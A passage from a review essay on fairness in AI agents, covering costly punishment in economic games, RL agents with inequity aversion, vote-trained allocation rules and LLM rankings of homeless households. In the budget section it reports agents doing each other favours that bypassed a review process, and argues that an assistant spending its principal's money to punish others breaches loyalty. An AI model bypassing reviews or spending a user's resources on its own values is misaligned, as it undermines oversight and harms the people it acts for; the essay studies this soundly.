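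Models often pay to punish other players, but their groups don't seem to benefit. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) finds that models bought punishment in a median of 97 percent of runs, though two Qwen3 models never did. Contributions fell furthest among the models that spent most on punishment, but the fall could also have prompted the spending. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the option to punish raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens, but model agents' final contributions fell slightly at every model size. Some of these agents punished the members who had contributed most. Spending on punishment is therefore weak evidence of a fairness norm unless we also know whom the model punishes.

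Models may also not consider paying to punish unless someone offers them the option. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), groups of models discussed what rules to adopt. In 30 runs they proposed many penalties, all for an authority to impose and none that a member would pay to inflict.

### Four kinds of cost

In all these experiments, the model gives up points or tokens that exist only in the prompt. There are at least three other ways to make fairness costly.

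| Kind of cost | What happens when the model pays |
|---|---|
| Points named in a prompt | A number in the conversation goes down |
| Task success | The model does worse at the job it was given |
| Compute or budget | The model has fewer words, turns or minutes left, or less money to spend |
| Training reward | Training makes the costly behaviour less likely in future |

A model can lose task success or compute even if nothing in its input reports the loss, whereas points awarded in a prompt exist only as text the model reads. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), for instance, an agent has a time budget and a budget for calls to language models, including the calls that keep the agent running. The run stops when either budget is used up. Whatever it had written about generosity, an agent that spent half its budget helping a stranger would have only half left for its task.

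No published experiment seems to require a model to give something up for fairness in either of these ways. The closest ones study help between agents. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) gave agents separate tasks and no shared reward. The agents still did each other favours that bypassed a review process in 58.8 percent of runs on one benchmark and 95 percent on another. The researchers also ask how the helper's turn budget affects these favours. If agents with fewer turns helped less, the budget might be changing how they treat others, but they would also have fewer opportunities to help.

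Experiments of this kind need a version in which agents lose nothing by helping. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents could send each other information without losing anything, and some models withheld it even when told to make the group succeed. If such a model also refused to help when it would lose something by helping, the refusal wouldn't show that the loss was the reason.

Researchers can combine costs by subtracting them from a reward. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) counts what an agent spends on each step as a negative reward and gives a successful agent a positive reward at the end. Suppose finishing a task is worth 10 cents and takes 4 cents of computing. An agent that spends another 3 cents on correcting an unfair division earns 3 cents instead of 6. This measures the cost of correcting unfairness in the same units as the task's reward,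 but that cost influences the agent only if the agent's instructions or training make it pursue the reward.

Training can do this without any mention of cost in the prompt. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) deducted a small amount of reward for every token an agent used for planning. During training, the agents planned less often and more briefly, while their scores hardly changed. A deduction for fair behaviour could presumably reduce it in the same way, and the next section covers agents that lose training reward when they act fairly.

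### Whether points in a prompt cost anything

Economists pay participants because people can use the money outside the laboratory. A model has no such use for its points, and giving up 9 of 10 doesn't change the network or leave the model with less of anything it could use later. On this view, a model that gives up points to punish sacrifices nothing and is only writing what a principled person might do. Liu and colleagues suggest that having no real stakes may make models apply the rule against unfairness more rigidly.

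In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to measure effort, such as counting zeros in a table. Promising money for correct answers had no detectable effect. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) likewise finds that imaginary payments hardly change how consistently models make economic choices. But when the researchers multiplied the stated stakes by 10, 100 and 1,000, the model Qwen became less consistent. So larger stated stakes can change a model's choices even if nobody pays out the money.

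Neither result settles the matter. A model may fail to improve for money because it is already doing its best, and still economise on points when a game calls for it. Three of the four models in *Outraged AI* did punish less as the price rose, and most models in *Fair Like Us?* refused every swap that would have helped another pirate but left the model itself worse off. The people in *Outraged AI* had little at stake either. Each point was worth 0.01 yuan, so someone who punished every unequal split at every price would have given up 2.25 yuan over the session. People still responded to the price, perhaps because they valued even such small sums or because they treated the points as a score, which a model could also do.

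Models also differ in how readily they give up points to back up an apology. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), every model apologised after exploiting a partner in a repeated game. When the researchers let the models add compensation, some did and others only apologised. The loss of points evidently influenced the models that only apologised, although the points were imaginary.

So points offered in a prompt can affect a model's choices, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret. If a model punishes unfairness as readily when it must give up 9 points as when it gives up none, fairness may strongly affect its choice, or the points may barely matter. Asking the model doesn't resolve this, because *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) finds that the weights models say they give to different costs often differ from those their decisions imply.

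A second purchase would help separate the two explanations. The experimenter could offer the same observer something unrelated to fairness, such as a hint for a later puzzle, at prices from 0 to 9 points. If the model buys the hint at every price, it is ignoring the points, and we can infer little from its willingness to punish. If it stops buying hints at 3 points but still pays 9 to punish, fairness outweighs points that it otherwise tries to save.

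### When the user pays

The argument that a model loses nothing by giving up points also matters much less in practice when the model acts for someone. Suppose an assistant orders supplies for a small firm and learns that a supplier has overcharged another customer. It can spend 9 dollars of the firm's money to file a complaint that will cost the supplier 20 dollars. The assistant has no more at stake than it had in the game, but the firm loses 9 dollars. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) makes the related point that when agents represent people, an unfair allocation among the agents can become an unfair distribution among the people.

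Low sensitivity to cost is then a fault as well as a puzzle. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that a human agent breaches her duty of loyalty if she puts her own values first in a way that deprives the person she represents of a benefit. An assistant that pays 9 dollars as readily as 1 to punish a supplier could do the same to the firm it works for. The firm might well approve of spending 1 dollar on the complaint but object to spending 9, so the assistant needs to know what fairness is worth to that firm, which it can't learn from an average of other people's choices.

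Models put prices on burdens to users, but those prices vary widely. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) tested whether models would accept money in return for a user's discomfort. For pain halfway to the most the user could tolerate, Llama, Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude began to accept at 1 to 5 euros, while GPT-4o required almost 150 euros and Mixtral refused altogether.

Results from games with imaginary points may not carry over to such cases. In Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum games, Llama 3.3 70B was far less generous when it advised a person than when it played for itself, so changing who bears the cost can greatly change a model's behaviour. To test whether this also holds for punishment, researchers could run three versions of the game from *Outraged AI*, in which the observer's 10 points belong to the model, to a user who will really be paid what is left, or to a budget that the model needs for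 its next task. The users should also state in advance the most they would pay to punish each split, so that researchers can check whether the model spends more of the users' money than the users would.

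## Agents and policies trained by reinforcement learning

An agent trained by reinforcement learning can lose training reward when it gives up points, whereas a language model that gives up points in a prompt may lose nothing. If fair behaviour lowers the agent's reward, training gradually removes that behaviour. An agent can therefore learn to act fairly only if fairness is rewarded. Designers can write fairness into the reward, self-interested agents can discover that fair offers earn more reward, or researchers can use people's votes as the reward.

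### Fairness written into the reward

Hughes and colleagues, a team at the AI company DeepMind, took the first approach in 2018. They gave agents the two penalties in Fehr and Schmidt's formula, weighted by α for having less than others and β for having more. That formula compares final payoffs, whereas agents in a video game collect rewards at different moments. If one agent eats an apple now and another eats one a second later, a comparison at each instant finds inequality where there is hardly any. The researchers therefore gave each agent a running total of its rewards that fades over time:

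$$e_i^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_i^{t-1} + r_i^t$$

Here r is the game reward at step t, and the product of the constants γ and λ is the fraction of the old total that carries over. The agent learns from r minus the formula's two penalties, which now compare running totals instead of final payoffs.

The running total changes what the weights mean. If 95 percent of it carries over at each step, an apple that no other agent matches brings a penalty at every later step, and these penalties add up to 20 times the first one. The best results came with α at 5 and β at 0.05. In this example, a β of 0.05 reduces the agent's reward by about one apple for every apple by which it leads. That is much more guilt than the same β would mean without a running total, so it can't be compared with the estimates of β for people.

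Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five agents in two games where each apple gives a reward of 1. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody removes waste from the water supply, and an agent can't eat while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch never recovers once the agents strip it bare. In both games, an agent can punish another, which lowers its own reward by 1 and the other agent's by 50. Ordinary self-interested agents did badly in both games.

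| | Agents averse to being ahead (guilt) | Agents averse to being behind (envy) |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | Large improvement, with two of the five agents doing most of the cleaning | No improvement |
| Harvest | Small improvement | Large improvement, even with one such agent in five |

Guilt works in Cleanup because a guilty agent that is eating more than the others can reduce its penalty by cleaning, which produces apples for them. Envy gives an agent no similar reason to clean. An envious agent can fine those who stay in the orchard, but a fine doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

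Harvest requires agents to hold back from overeating, and guilt does little to help. Whether an agent is ahead depends on which apples happen to be near it, and that changes quickly. A fine from an envious agent reaches the overeater while it is overeating. Timing seems to matter a good deal in both games, because the benefits disappeared when the researchers delayed the penalties. An agent has trouble connecting overeating with the damage it causes, because the damage appears much later, but the penalty for inequality discourages overeating before then.

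Both solutions burden the fair agents. Each fine destroys 51 apples' worth of reward, and Harvest groups lost a great deal of reward this way. A lone envious agent also gives up some of its own reward for every fine, while the whole group benefits from the surviving apples. Guilty agents avoid this waste but are easy to exploit, because selfish agents have no reason to clean if someone else will do it. Guilt solved Cleanup only when guilty agents made up a large part of the group, and a developer whose agent will meet other developers' agents can't count on there being that many.

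Hughes and colleagues also built small games that resemble the dictator game. In one, an agent could press a button to send its remaining apples to another player. Self-interested agents didn't press it, but guilty agents often did, even though pressing could only reduce the number of apples they ate. In another, envious agents removed a richer player's apples and gained none themselves. Measured in apples, these agents pass the test of giving something up for fairness. Measured in the reward they were trained on, they gave up nothing, because the smaller penalty for inequality made up for the lost apples.

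This is the clearest case in the literature of an AI system with a preference about fairness, since its designers wrote the preference down. However, the preference is for equal payoffs regardless of merit, so an agent that spends the whole game cleaning has no claim to more apples than one that does nothing. It also isn't a norm in Bicchieri's sense, because the penalties depend on what others have and would stay the same if every other agent stopped caring about equality.

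### Fair offers without a fairness term

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding fairness*, rewarded each agent only for its own payoff, not for fairness. Two agents played the ultimatum game repeatedly, taking turns as proposer and responder. The proposer offered 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8 of the pot, and the responder set one of the same three amounts as the least it would accept.

The agents used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning agent keeps a table that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation, where the situation here is what both players did in the previous round. It nearly always takes the action with the highest value, and in this study it picked at random once in 100 rounds. After each round, it updates the value of the action it took:

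$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\left[\pi + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here π is the payoff from the round and s′ is the new situation. The learning rate η determines how fast new results replace old experience, and the discount factor γ determines how much future payoffs count. When η was small and γ large, most agents came to offer half and to reject anything less. When γ was small, agents mostly settled on offers of 0.3. When both were large, their behavior had no stable pattern.

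A simplified calculation shows why the future matters. Suppose a responder always has the same role and can accept a low offer every round, or refuse for k rounds until the proposer gives in and offers half from then on. Refusing pays if

$$\gamma^k \times 0.5 > \text{the low offer}$$

Refusing a low offer of 0.3 is worthwhile up to four times when γ is 0.9, but refusing even once is never worthwhile when γ is 0.1. The table compares this calculation with what the agents did when γ was 0.9 and η was 0.1.

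| Low offer | Refusals worth making | Share of fair offers and demands |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15 | Nearly all |
| 0.25 | 6 | About 80% |
| 0.45 | 0 | About half |

The calculation gets the direction right but doesn't explain everything, since half of the agents still ended up with an even split when holding out for it wasn't worthwhile. Zheng and colleagues describe how this can happen. Early in training, the agents drop needlessly generous offers and demands that lead to refusals. Most pairs then settle into one of two patterns, either offering and demanding half or offering and accepting the low amount, and an occasional random move rarely dislodges them. The results were similar whether the roles were fixed or random. In a ring of 50 agents playing their neighbours, the fair pattern appeared more than 80 percent of the time.

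### A norm or a bargain

Zheng and colleagues conclude that self-interest is enough to explain fair behaviour. It is enough to explain an even split between agents who meet repeatedly and remember past encounters. But that split is a bargaining equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone. The pattern with low offers is also an equilibrium, and the agents' only reason to prefer one to the other is what each of them earns.

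Four changes to the game would help to separate a bargain from a norm or a preference:

- Tell the agents which round is the last and train them on games that end. A self-interested responder should learn to accept 0.3 in the last round, while someone who follows a norm of equal division may still refuse it.
- Take away the responder's power to refuse. This turns the game into a dictator game, where a Q-learning agent should learn to give nothing.
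- Replace the middle offer of 0.5 with 0.4. If pairs settle on 0.4 just as readily, equality has nothing to do with it.
- Let the agents observe what other pairs do and what they punish, then change it. Someone following a norm should respond even if her own partner's behaviour stays the same.

People differ from these agents on at least the second point, since many give money away in dictator games. They also reject low offers from strangers they don't expect to meet again. People may learn to refuse such offers in lasting relationships and carry the habit into the laboratory. If so, self-interest could explain where the habit came from, even though it no longer benefits them in the experiment.

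*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that people also take the future into account. In repeated trust games, where one player invests money with another who may keep it all, experienced players trusted each other much less when they knew the game would end after a set number of rounds. The review also describes a study in which agents on a two-dimensional grid reached fairer outcomes through Q-learning than by copying successful neighbours.

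According to the review, few experiments have directly tested whether people learn in this way, and other models of limited rationality may reproduce the same behaviour. The speed of learning is another problem, because the agents in *Decoding fairness* needed far more practice than any person gets in a laboratory. They took around 60,000 rounds just to stop making deals that failed, and the researchers measured the final pattern after 100 million.

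### Training a rule on votes

The agents described so far were players dividing rewards among themselves. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a system to divide money between people in a way that would win their votes.

Four players receive coins in each of ten rounds. One player, the "head", gets 10 coins, and the other three, the "tails", each get 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, depending on the group. Chance decides who is the head. Each player secretly puts some coins into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60 percent, and a rule then divides it among the players. Koster and colleagues used three standard rules for comparison:

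- Under the strict egalitarian rule, everyone gets an equal part of the fund.
- Under the libertarian rule, each player gets back 1.6 times what he or she put in.
- Under the liberal egalitarian rule, players' parts are proportional to the fraction of their own coins that they put in.

Suppose the tails have 4 coins each and contribute all of them, while the head contributes 5 of her 10. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2. The table shows what each player has at the end of the round, including any coins she kept.

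| Rule | Head | Each tail |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | 13 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 8.9 | 7.8 |

The liberal egalitarian rule is close to meritocracy, since players choose what they contribute but not how many coins they start with. Its practical weakness is that the head would end the round with 10 coins instead of 8.9 if she contributed nothing, while each tail would end with only 6.4. In the experiments, heads facing this rule contributed little, which shrank the fund for everyone. Under the strict egalitarian rule, contributions fell over time because players could benefit from others' contributions without contributing themselves.

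To search for a better rule, the researchers first collected games from about 4,000 people and trained neural networks to imitate them. These simulated players predicted how much a person would contribute after seeing what happened in earlier rounds. The researchers also needed simulated votes. They had found that people's votes depended most on their payouts from the fund relative to their starting coins, so the probability of voting for rule A over rule B was

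$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1.4\,(y_A-y_B)}}$$

where y is a player's payouts under a rule, added up over the game and divided by her coins per round. If rule A pays a head 5 coins more than rule B over the whole game, she votes for it with a probability of 67 percent. The same 5 coins win over a tail who starts with 4 coins 85 percent of the time.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train another network, the rule designer, to divide the fund based on each player's starting coins and contributions in the current round. Its reward was the expected number of simulated votes it would win against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a tournament among the standard rules and mixtures of them. New groups of people then played under the learned rule and a rival rule, and voted for the one they wanted in a paid bonus game. The researchers added data from such games to the training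 set and repeated the process.

### What the learned rule rewarded

The learned rule paid people according to the fraction of their coins that they contributed, so it compensated those who had the bad luck to start with fewer coins. But it returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of their coins. It won a majority of votes against each rival rule.

| Rival | Votes for the learned rule |
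|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian rule | 66% |
| Libertarian rule | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian rule | 55% |
| Rule trained with simulated self-interested players | 57% |
| Trained human referees | 63% |

The learned rule's closest result was against the liberal egalitarian rule, where it won 951 of 1,744 votes, or 55 percent. A table in the paper puts the total at 1,768, which would lower the share to 54 percent. Support also varied widely between groups. When all four players started with 10 coins, 65 percent voted for the learned rule, but when the tail players started with 2, 44 percent did.

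In groups where players had equal coins, the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules are identical, and both pay 1.6 times what a player contributed. Voters still preferred the learned rule, so its advantage in these groups can't have come from helping poorer players. It probably came from the rule's harsh treatment of people who contributed little, which also encouraged others to contribute.

The human referees were 61 former players who trained for up to an hour and earned 2 pounds for each vote. They refereed groups where the tails had 4 coins. Compared with the learned rule, they were reluctant to give the head a low payout. They also rewarded the tails too little for contributing a large share of their coins. This is some evidence that the system found a rule people like but wouldn't readily invent. However, the referees practised on only three games, while the system trained on millions.

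### Why a majority isn't a norm

The learned rule won votes by benefiting the voters. Its training reward contained no term for fairness, and the simulated voters considered only their own payouts. Koster and colleagues describe the real players' voting as mostly, though not exclusively, self-interested. In a questionnaire after the vote, players' beliefs about which rule would make them better off were by far the best predictor of their votes. Their views on which rule was fairer also predicted their votes, but less strongly.

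When recipients vote, their choices reflect both their views of fairness and their own interests, unlike an impartial spectator's choice. Three of the four voters here were tails. With a different mix of rich and poor players, the same method could produce a different rule even if no one's view of fairness changed.

The rule trained with simulated self-interested players shows how little a majority protects a minority. It ignored the head and paid mostly the tails, who had three of the four votes. It failed with real players because heads stopped contributing, which left less money for everyone. When the tails have 2 coins each, the head controls 10 of the group's 16 coins, so the tails benefit from keeping her willing to contribute. A poor minority with nothing to withhold would not have this protection. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the risk of a tyranny of the majority and suggest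 that designers could add constraints to protect particular groups. They present the method as a way to propose rules to human policymakers and reject letting an AI system govern.

The learned rule does well on the relevance test, partly by design. The network treats players identically regardless of seat, and the only information it receives about them is their coins and contributions. But, like a policy trained on raters' judgments, it has no information about what people now expect or believe others ought to do, so it can't respond if those views change.

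The group's next study, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), used a game in which a system hands out a common resource and each recipient decides how much to give back. The system was trained only to maximise the players' total return, not to win their votes. It still learned to redistribute, and players made roughly equal gains, presumably because people who receive nothing can't give anything back, which lowers the total. The researchers then studied the learned policy and wrote a simpler version that they could explain. It performed about as well and was more popular with players.

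A brief search found no study by this group from 2025 or 2026. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) studies a related problem, in which players share resources only with their neighbours in a network. It compares a learned policy with equal and proportional division, and examines whether people could reduce the learned policy to simpler rules.

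### Fine-tuning on computed choices

Developers can also give a language model a preference without collecting votes or ratings. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, wrote a utility function, calculated the choices that maximise it, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on those choices. This is imitation rather than reinforcement learning, but the utility function serves the same purpose as a designed reward.

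One version of the model learned from the choices of a purely self-interested player. The other learned from a "moral" player who also asks what would happen if everyone acted as she does, an idea from the philosopher Immanuel Kant. Her utility is

$$U(x) = (1-\kappa)\,\pi(x,\hat{y}) + \kappa\,\pi(x,x)$$

Here π(x, ŷ) is her expected payoff from strategy x, given her beliefs ŷ about the other player, and π(x, x) is her expected payoff if the other player also used x. The researchers set the moral weight, κ (kappa), to 0.5.

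Both versions trained only on prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moves first and the other sees the move. In an example game, both players get 81 if they cooperate and 38 if they both betray. If only one betrays, that player gets 90 and the other gets 34. Either player may move first. One player is deciding whether to repay cooperation if she moves second, and she believes that people cooperate about as often as they did in an earlier experiment.

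| Strategy: cooperate when moving first, and when moving second | Payoff against people | Payoff if everyone did this | Moral utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betray a player who cooperated | 51.2 | 62.0 | 56.6 |
| Cooperate with a player who cooperated | 49.7 | 81.0 | 65.3 |

Both strategies betray a player who betrayed first. A self-interested player chooses the first because it earns 1.5 more on average, while a moral player chooses the second because everyone would do much better if everyone followed it.

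Lu and colleagues gave each version 400 examples with the reasoning written out, then tested it on prisoner's dilemmas, trust games and ultimatum games. The human figures come from an experiment by Van Leeuwen and Alger.

| | People | Original GPT-4o | Self-interested version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repays cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Returns money in the trust game | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
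| Offers an even split in the ultimatum game | 51% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Accepts 15 when the proposer takes 85 | 81% | 54% | 0% | 2% |

The training clearly changed behaviour in the kind of game it covered. A prompt describing the same preferences did not change it, since GPT-4o kept cooperating at high rates with little regard for the payoffs.

The trained behaviour transferred much less well to the other games. A self-interested player never returns money in a one-off trust game, yet the self-interested version did so more than half the time. Both versions also refused an offer of 15 almost every time, although refusal left them with only 10. Neither utility function explains this, since neither includes a dislike of inequality and taking the 15 gives higher utility under both. These refusals would look like a strong fairness norm to anyone who didn't know how the researchers had trained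 the models.

Lu and colleagues fitted a utility function with inequity aversion to the choices and found that the moral version kept some of the original model's inequity aversion. The original, GPT-4o, had a β of 0.61, compared with 0.24 for people. The moral version still had a β of 0.44, though its training examples assumed zero. Its moral weight was 0.41, fairly close to the intended 0.5. Lu and colleagues treat these numbers as summaries of behaviour and do not claim that they describe what happens inside the model.

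Two tests outside these games were more encouraging. In one, the models set prices while competing with another seller. When the prompt invited collusion, all of them charged more than the competitive price, but the original GPT-4o charged the most and the moral version charged the least. In the other, the models were asked whether a self-driving car should sacrifice its passengers to save more people. Both trained versions approved, but the self-interested one became less willing to buy such a car when family members would be riding in it, while the moral one gave the same answer whoever the passengers were.

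That consistency makes the moral version a poor example of a norm follower in Bicchieri's sense. The Kantian part of its utility function evaluates each action as if everyone took it, whatever others really do or expect. The self-interested part depends on beliefs about other players, but the researchers used the same beliefs in all their training calculations. The training therefore included no examples in which the right choice changed because other people's behaviour had changed. A more direct attempt to train a model to follow a norm would add such examples and use a utility function that assigns more value to following a rule when others follow it and approve of it.

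## Comparison with real decisions in homelessness services

Most claimants in the experiments so far were imaginary. In homelessness services, researchers can compare a language model's choices with an official score and a caseworker's decision about the same real household.

### Scores and principles

Homelessness services in American cities offer emergency shelter beds, longer stays in transitional housing with support, and permanent supportive housing. The more intensive kinds of housing are scarce, and federal policy requires local services to consider vulnerability when deciding who gets them.

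More than a thousand communities in North America have measured vulnerability with the VI-SPDAT, a short questionnaire with versions for single adults, families and young people. Its questions include where people usually sleep and whether anyone has attacked them since they became homeless. The answers earn points, and households with more points get higher priority. The questionnaire has since fallen out of favour, partly because researchers found that it was racially biased and predicted outcomes poorly.

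Elster's *Local Justice* (1992) studies how institutions such as draft boards and universities develop rules for allocating their own scarce goods. The rules are local because a principle that people accept in one setting may seem wrong in another. *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Das, 2021) describes three common principles based on welfare: helping those who are worst off now, those who will be best off afterwards, or those who will gain most. A city with one place in transitional housing and three applicants might choose a different person under each principle.

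| Household | Chance of staying housed without the place | Chance with it | Gain | Principle that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30% | 20 points | Greatest need |
| B | 40% | 80% | 40 points | Greatest gain |
| C | 75% | 90% | 15 points | Best final state |

If all places are alike, giving them to those who would gain most is also efficient, because it produces the largest total benefit. Das says that homelessness services in most of the United States prioritize those with the greatest need. Other institutions use queues or lotteries, without considering welfare.

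Rules also change how people behave. Roth (1993), in a review of *Local Justice*, reports that doctors put fetuses on a transplant waiting list to build up waiting time. Das mentions reports that people seeking homelessness services in Los Angeles gave false answers to improve their scores. A household's official score can therefore be inaccurate even if the formula is sound.

### What caseworkers did before the scores

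Caseworkers can depart from a score, and for years caseworkers in St. Louis had no formula to follow. In *Discretionary Trees*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2023) examined records of 12,715 households that first entered the city's system between 2007 and 2014. They tested how well a household's recorded characteristics predicted the help it got. They measured this with the AUC, the chance that a prediction ranks a random household that got a service above a random one that didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

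Rules with at most four steps predicted which households caseworkers assigned to transitional housing with an AUC of 0.87, and to emergency shelter with an AUC of 0.76. A more complex model reached 0.94 and 0.95 respectively, so caseworkers were treating similar households similarly. The simple rules generally favoured men for transitional housing, which the researchers think may reflect health problems or addiction. Consistent decisions can still be unfair, though, because caseworkers may share a bias.

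The simple rules mispredicted the assignments of roughly a quarter of households, and the researchers treat these as cases where caseworkers used discretion. In 688 of them, the rules predicted a shelter bed but the caseworker assigned transitional housing. These households were less vulnerable than others with the same prediction, but they stood to gain more from transitional housing, according to statistical estimates that the caseworkers never saw. Caseworkers seem to have prioritized greatest gain over greatest need here. They had a reason to, because funders judge agencies by how many households stay out of homelessness.

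### Ten pairs of households

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, compared language models with both kinds of judgment. They began with ten pairs of household profiles that Kube and colleagues had shown to 458 members of the public in 2022. For each pair, participants assigned one household to transitional housing and the other to emergency shelter. Some favoured the household more likely to become homeless again, which the researchers call a vulnerability orientation. Others favoured the household at lower risk, which the researchers call an outcome orientation.

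The researchers asked eight models, including GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, about each of the same pairs ten times. When given only facts such as income, disability and number of children, the models usually repeated their choice for a given pair, but they favoured the more vulnerable household in some pairs and the less vulnerable one in others. People did much the same. When given only the estimated risks, all the models consistently favoured the lower-risk household except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which chose the more vulnerable one 94 percent of the time.

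When given both the facts and the estimates, most models moved towards the orientation they had shown with estimates alone. In this task they therefore resembled ordinary people, who don't make the real decisions about allocating housing.

### Ranking real households

The main test used questionnaires that 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people in St. Louis completed between 2021 and 2024. Because the answers were confidential, Pokharel and colleagues ran two small open models, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek's 7B chat model, on their own computers. Neither was among the eight models in the first task.

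Language models are unreliable at ranking hundreds of cases at once, so the researchers had them compare two households at a time. They sampled about 40 percent of all possible pairs, or roughly 21,000 comparisons for the single adults alone. They then used a method called Rank Centrality to turn the choices into a ranking. It works like a token that moves between households, usually towards the one the model preferred. The more time the token spends at a household, the higher that household ranks.

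The researchers ran the whole procedure twice with each model. The table shows Spearman correlations, where 1 means two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one reverses the other.

| | Single adults | Families | Young people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's first run with its second | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek's first run with its second | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Llama's two runs with the VI-SPDAT | −0.18, −0.19 | −0.07, −0.20 | −0.15, −0.16 |
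| DeepSeek's two runs with the VI-SPDAT | 0.12, 0.07 | 0.22, 0.17 | 0.06, 0.04 |

Suppose St. Louis had 65 places for the 325 single adults. With a correlation of 0.25, and assuming scores follow a bell curve, only about 20 people would get a place under both of Llama's rankings, compared with 13 if the rankings were unrelated. The other 45 or so who got a place in the first run would lose it in the second, although nothing about them had changed.

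The models' rankings also agreed poorly with a second official score, which measures medical frailty (correlations between −0.03 and 0.16). The paper gives no correlation between the two models, but they evidently ranked households differently, because Llama's rankings all had slightly negative correlations with the VI-SPDAT and DeepSeek's all had slightly positive ones.

To find out what drove the rankings, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the questionnaire answers. The most influential answers changed from run to run. Living in a car, for example, moved a family in opposite directions in Llama's first and second rankings. Unanswered questions also affected the rankings. Some of the instability between runs may come from the analysis, which estimated the effects of a great many answers from a few hundred households.

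### Whether the rankings followed a principle

Pokharel and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions aren't consistent with any of the principles of local justice. They have good evidence that the decisions don't follow the principle of greatest need, at least when need is measured by the two official scores. Their evidence against the other principles is indirect, because they didn't compare the rankings with households' expected outcomes or gains.

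It comes from the models' inconsistency between runs. A ranking that changes at random from run to run can't closely follow any fixed principle, but it could still partly follow one. Its correlation with a fixed ranking can be at most roughly the square root of the correlation between two runs. For Llama's ranking of single adults, that limit is about 0.5, so a moderate preference is still possible.

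Llama might, for instance, have favoured households that were likely to do well. This would explain its negative correlations with the VI-SPDAT, and most models in the first task also favoured such households when given risk estimates. The prompt allowed this because it included no instruction to choose the more vulnerable household. It mentioned that providers consider need and available resources, but the question was only which household to "prioritize". Giving a place to household C in the earlier example would follow a recognised principle, though not the one that St. Louis had adopted.

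A follow-up, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, distinguishes two kinds of inconsistency using the same households. Within a run, a model's choices can be circular (A over B, B over C and C over A). For a large number of households, the coefficient of consistency is approximately

$$\zeta \approx 1 - 4r$$

where r is the share of all groups of three that form such a circle. Someone who flips a coin for every comparison produces circles a quarter of the time and scores about 0. A judge with circles in 5 percent of groups scores 0.8. The other kind of inconsistency appears between runs, when the final rankings differ.

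Of the three small models in the follow-up, Llama had the fewest circles for all three groups of households. Qwen produced the most stable rankings, even though it had the most circles for families and young people. More comparisons can make a final ranking more stable, but they don't make the individual judgments less contradictory. Neither measure shows that a ranking is fair, since a model that always put men first would score perfectly on both.

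### Caseworkers as a standard

*Street-Level AI* also tested whether the rankings predicted which households got one of the three most intensive services. The table gives the AUC for each ranking.

| Ranking | Single adults | Families | Young people |
|---|---|---|---|
| VI-SPDAT | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Medical frailty score | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Llama, two runs | 0.62, 0.62 | 0.52, 0.54 | 0.51, 0.53 |
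| DeepSeek, two runs | 0.52, 0.51 | 0.51, 0.54 | 0.54, 0.51 |

Llama predicted decisions about single adults a little less well than the VI-SPDAT did, but only 68 of these adults got an intensive service, and the margins of error overlap. For families and young people, no ranking did much better than guessing.

The models' AUCs may even be too high. All 12 are above 0.5, but several of the rankings are close to noise, so some should have fallen below 0.5 by chance. Some statistical software automatically reverses a ranking when this gives a higher AUC. If that happened here, Llama's 0.62 could mean that it tended to rank people who got help below those who didn't, which would fit its negative correlation with the VI-SPDAT.

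Even a correct AUC wouldn't show whether the model or the caseworker was right. A caseworker has met the household and may know things the questionnaire may not record, such as that a tenant's sister has offered her a room or that the only free flat is up three flights of stairs. Whether a household got a service also depended on what was available at the time. And caseworkers can be unfair, so a model might agree with them because it copied their bias, or disagree because it corrected it.

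The model in *Discretionary Trees* reached an AUC of 0.94 after training on caseworkers' past decisions, but the official scores and the language models had no such training. Researchers could train a similar model on the decisions from 2021 to 2024 to find out how well the questionnaire can predict them. If that model's AUC were only 0.65, the language models' results would look much less like a failure.

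The inconsistency within each model's own answers is stronger evidence against using the models, because it doesn't depend on assuming that the official score or the caseworkers are correct. But this evidence covers only two small models, and larger ones might be more consistent.

### When need comes first and help is very scarce

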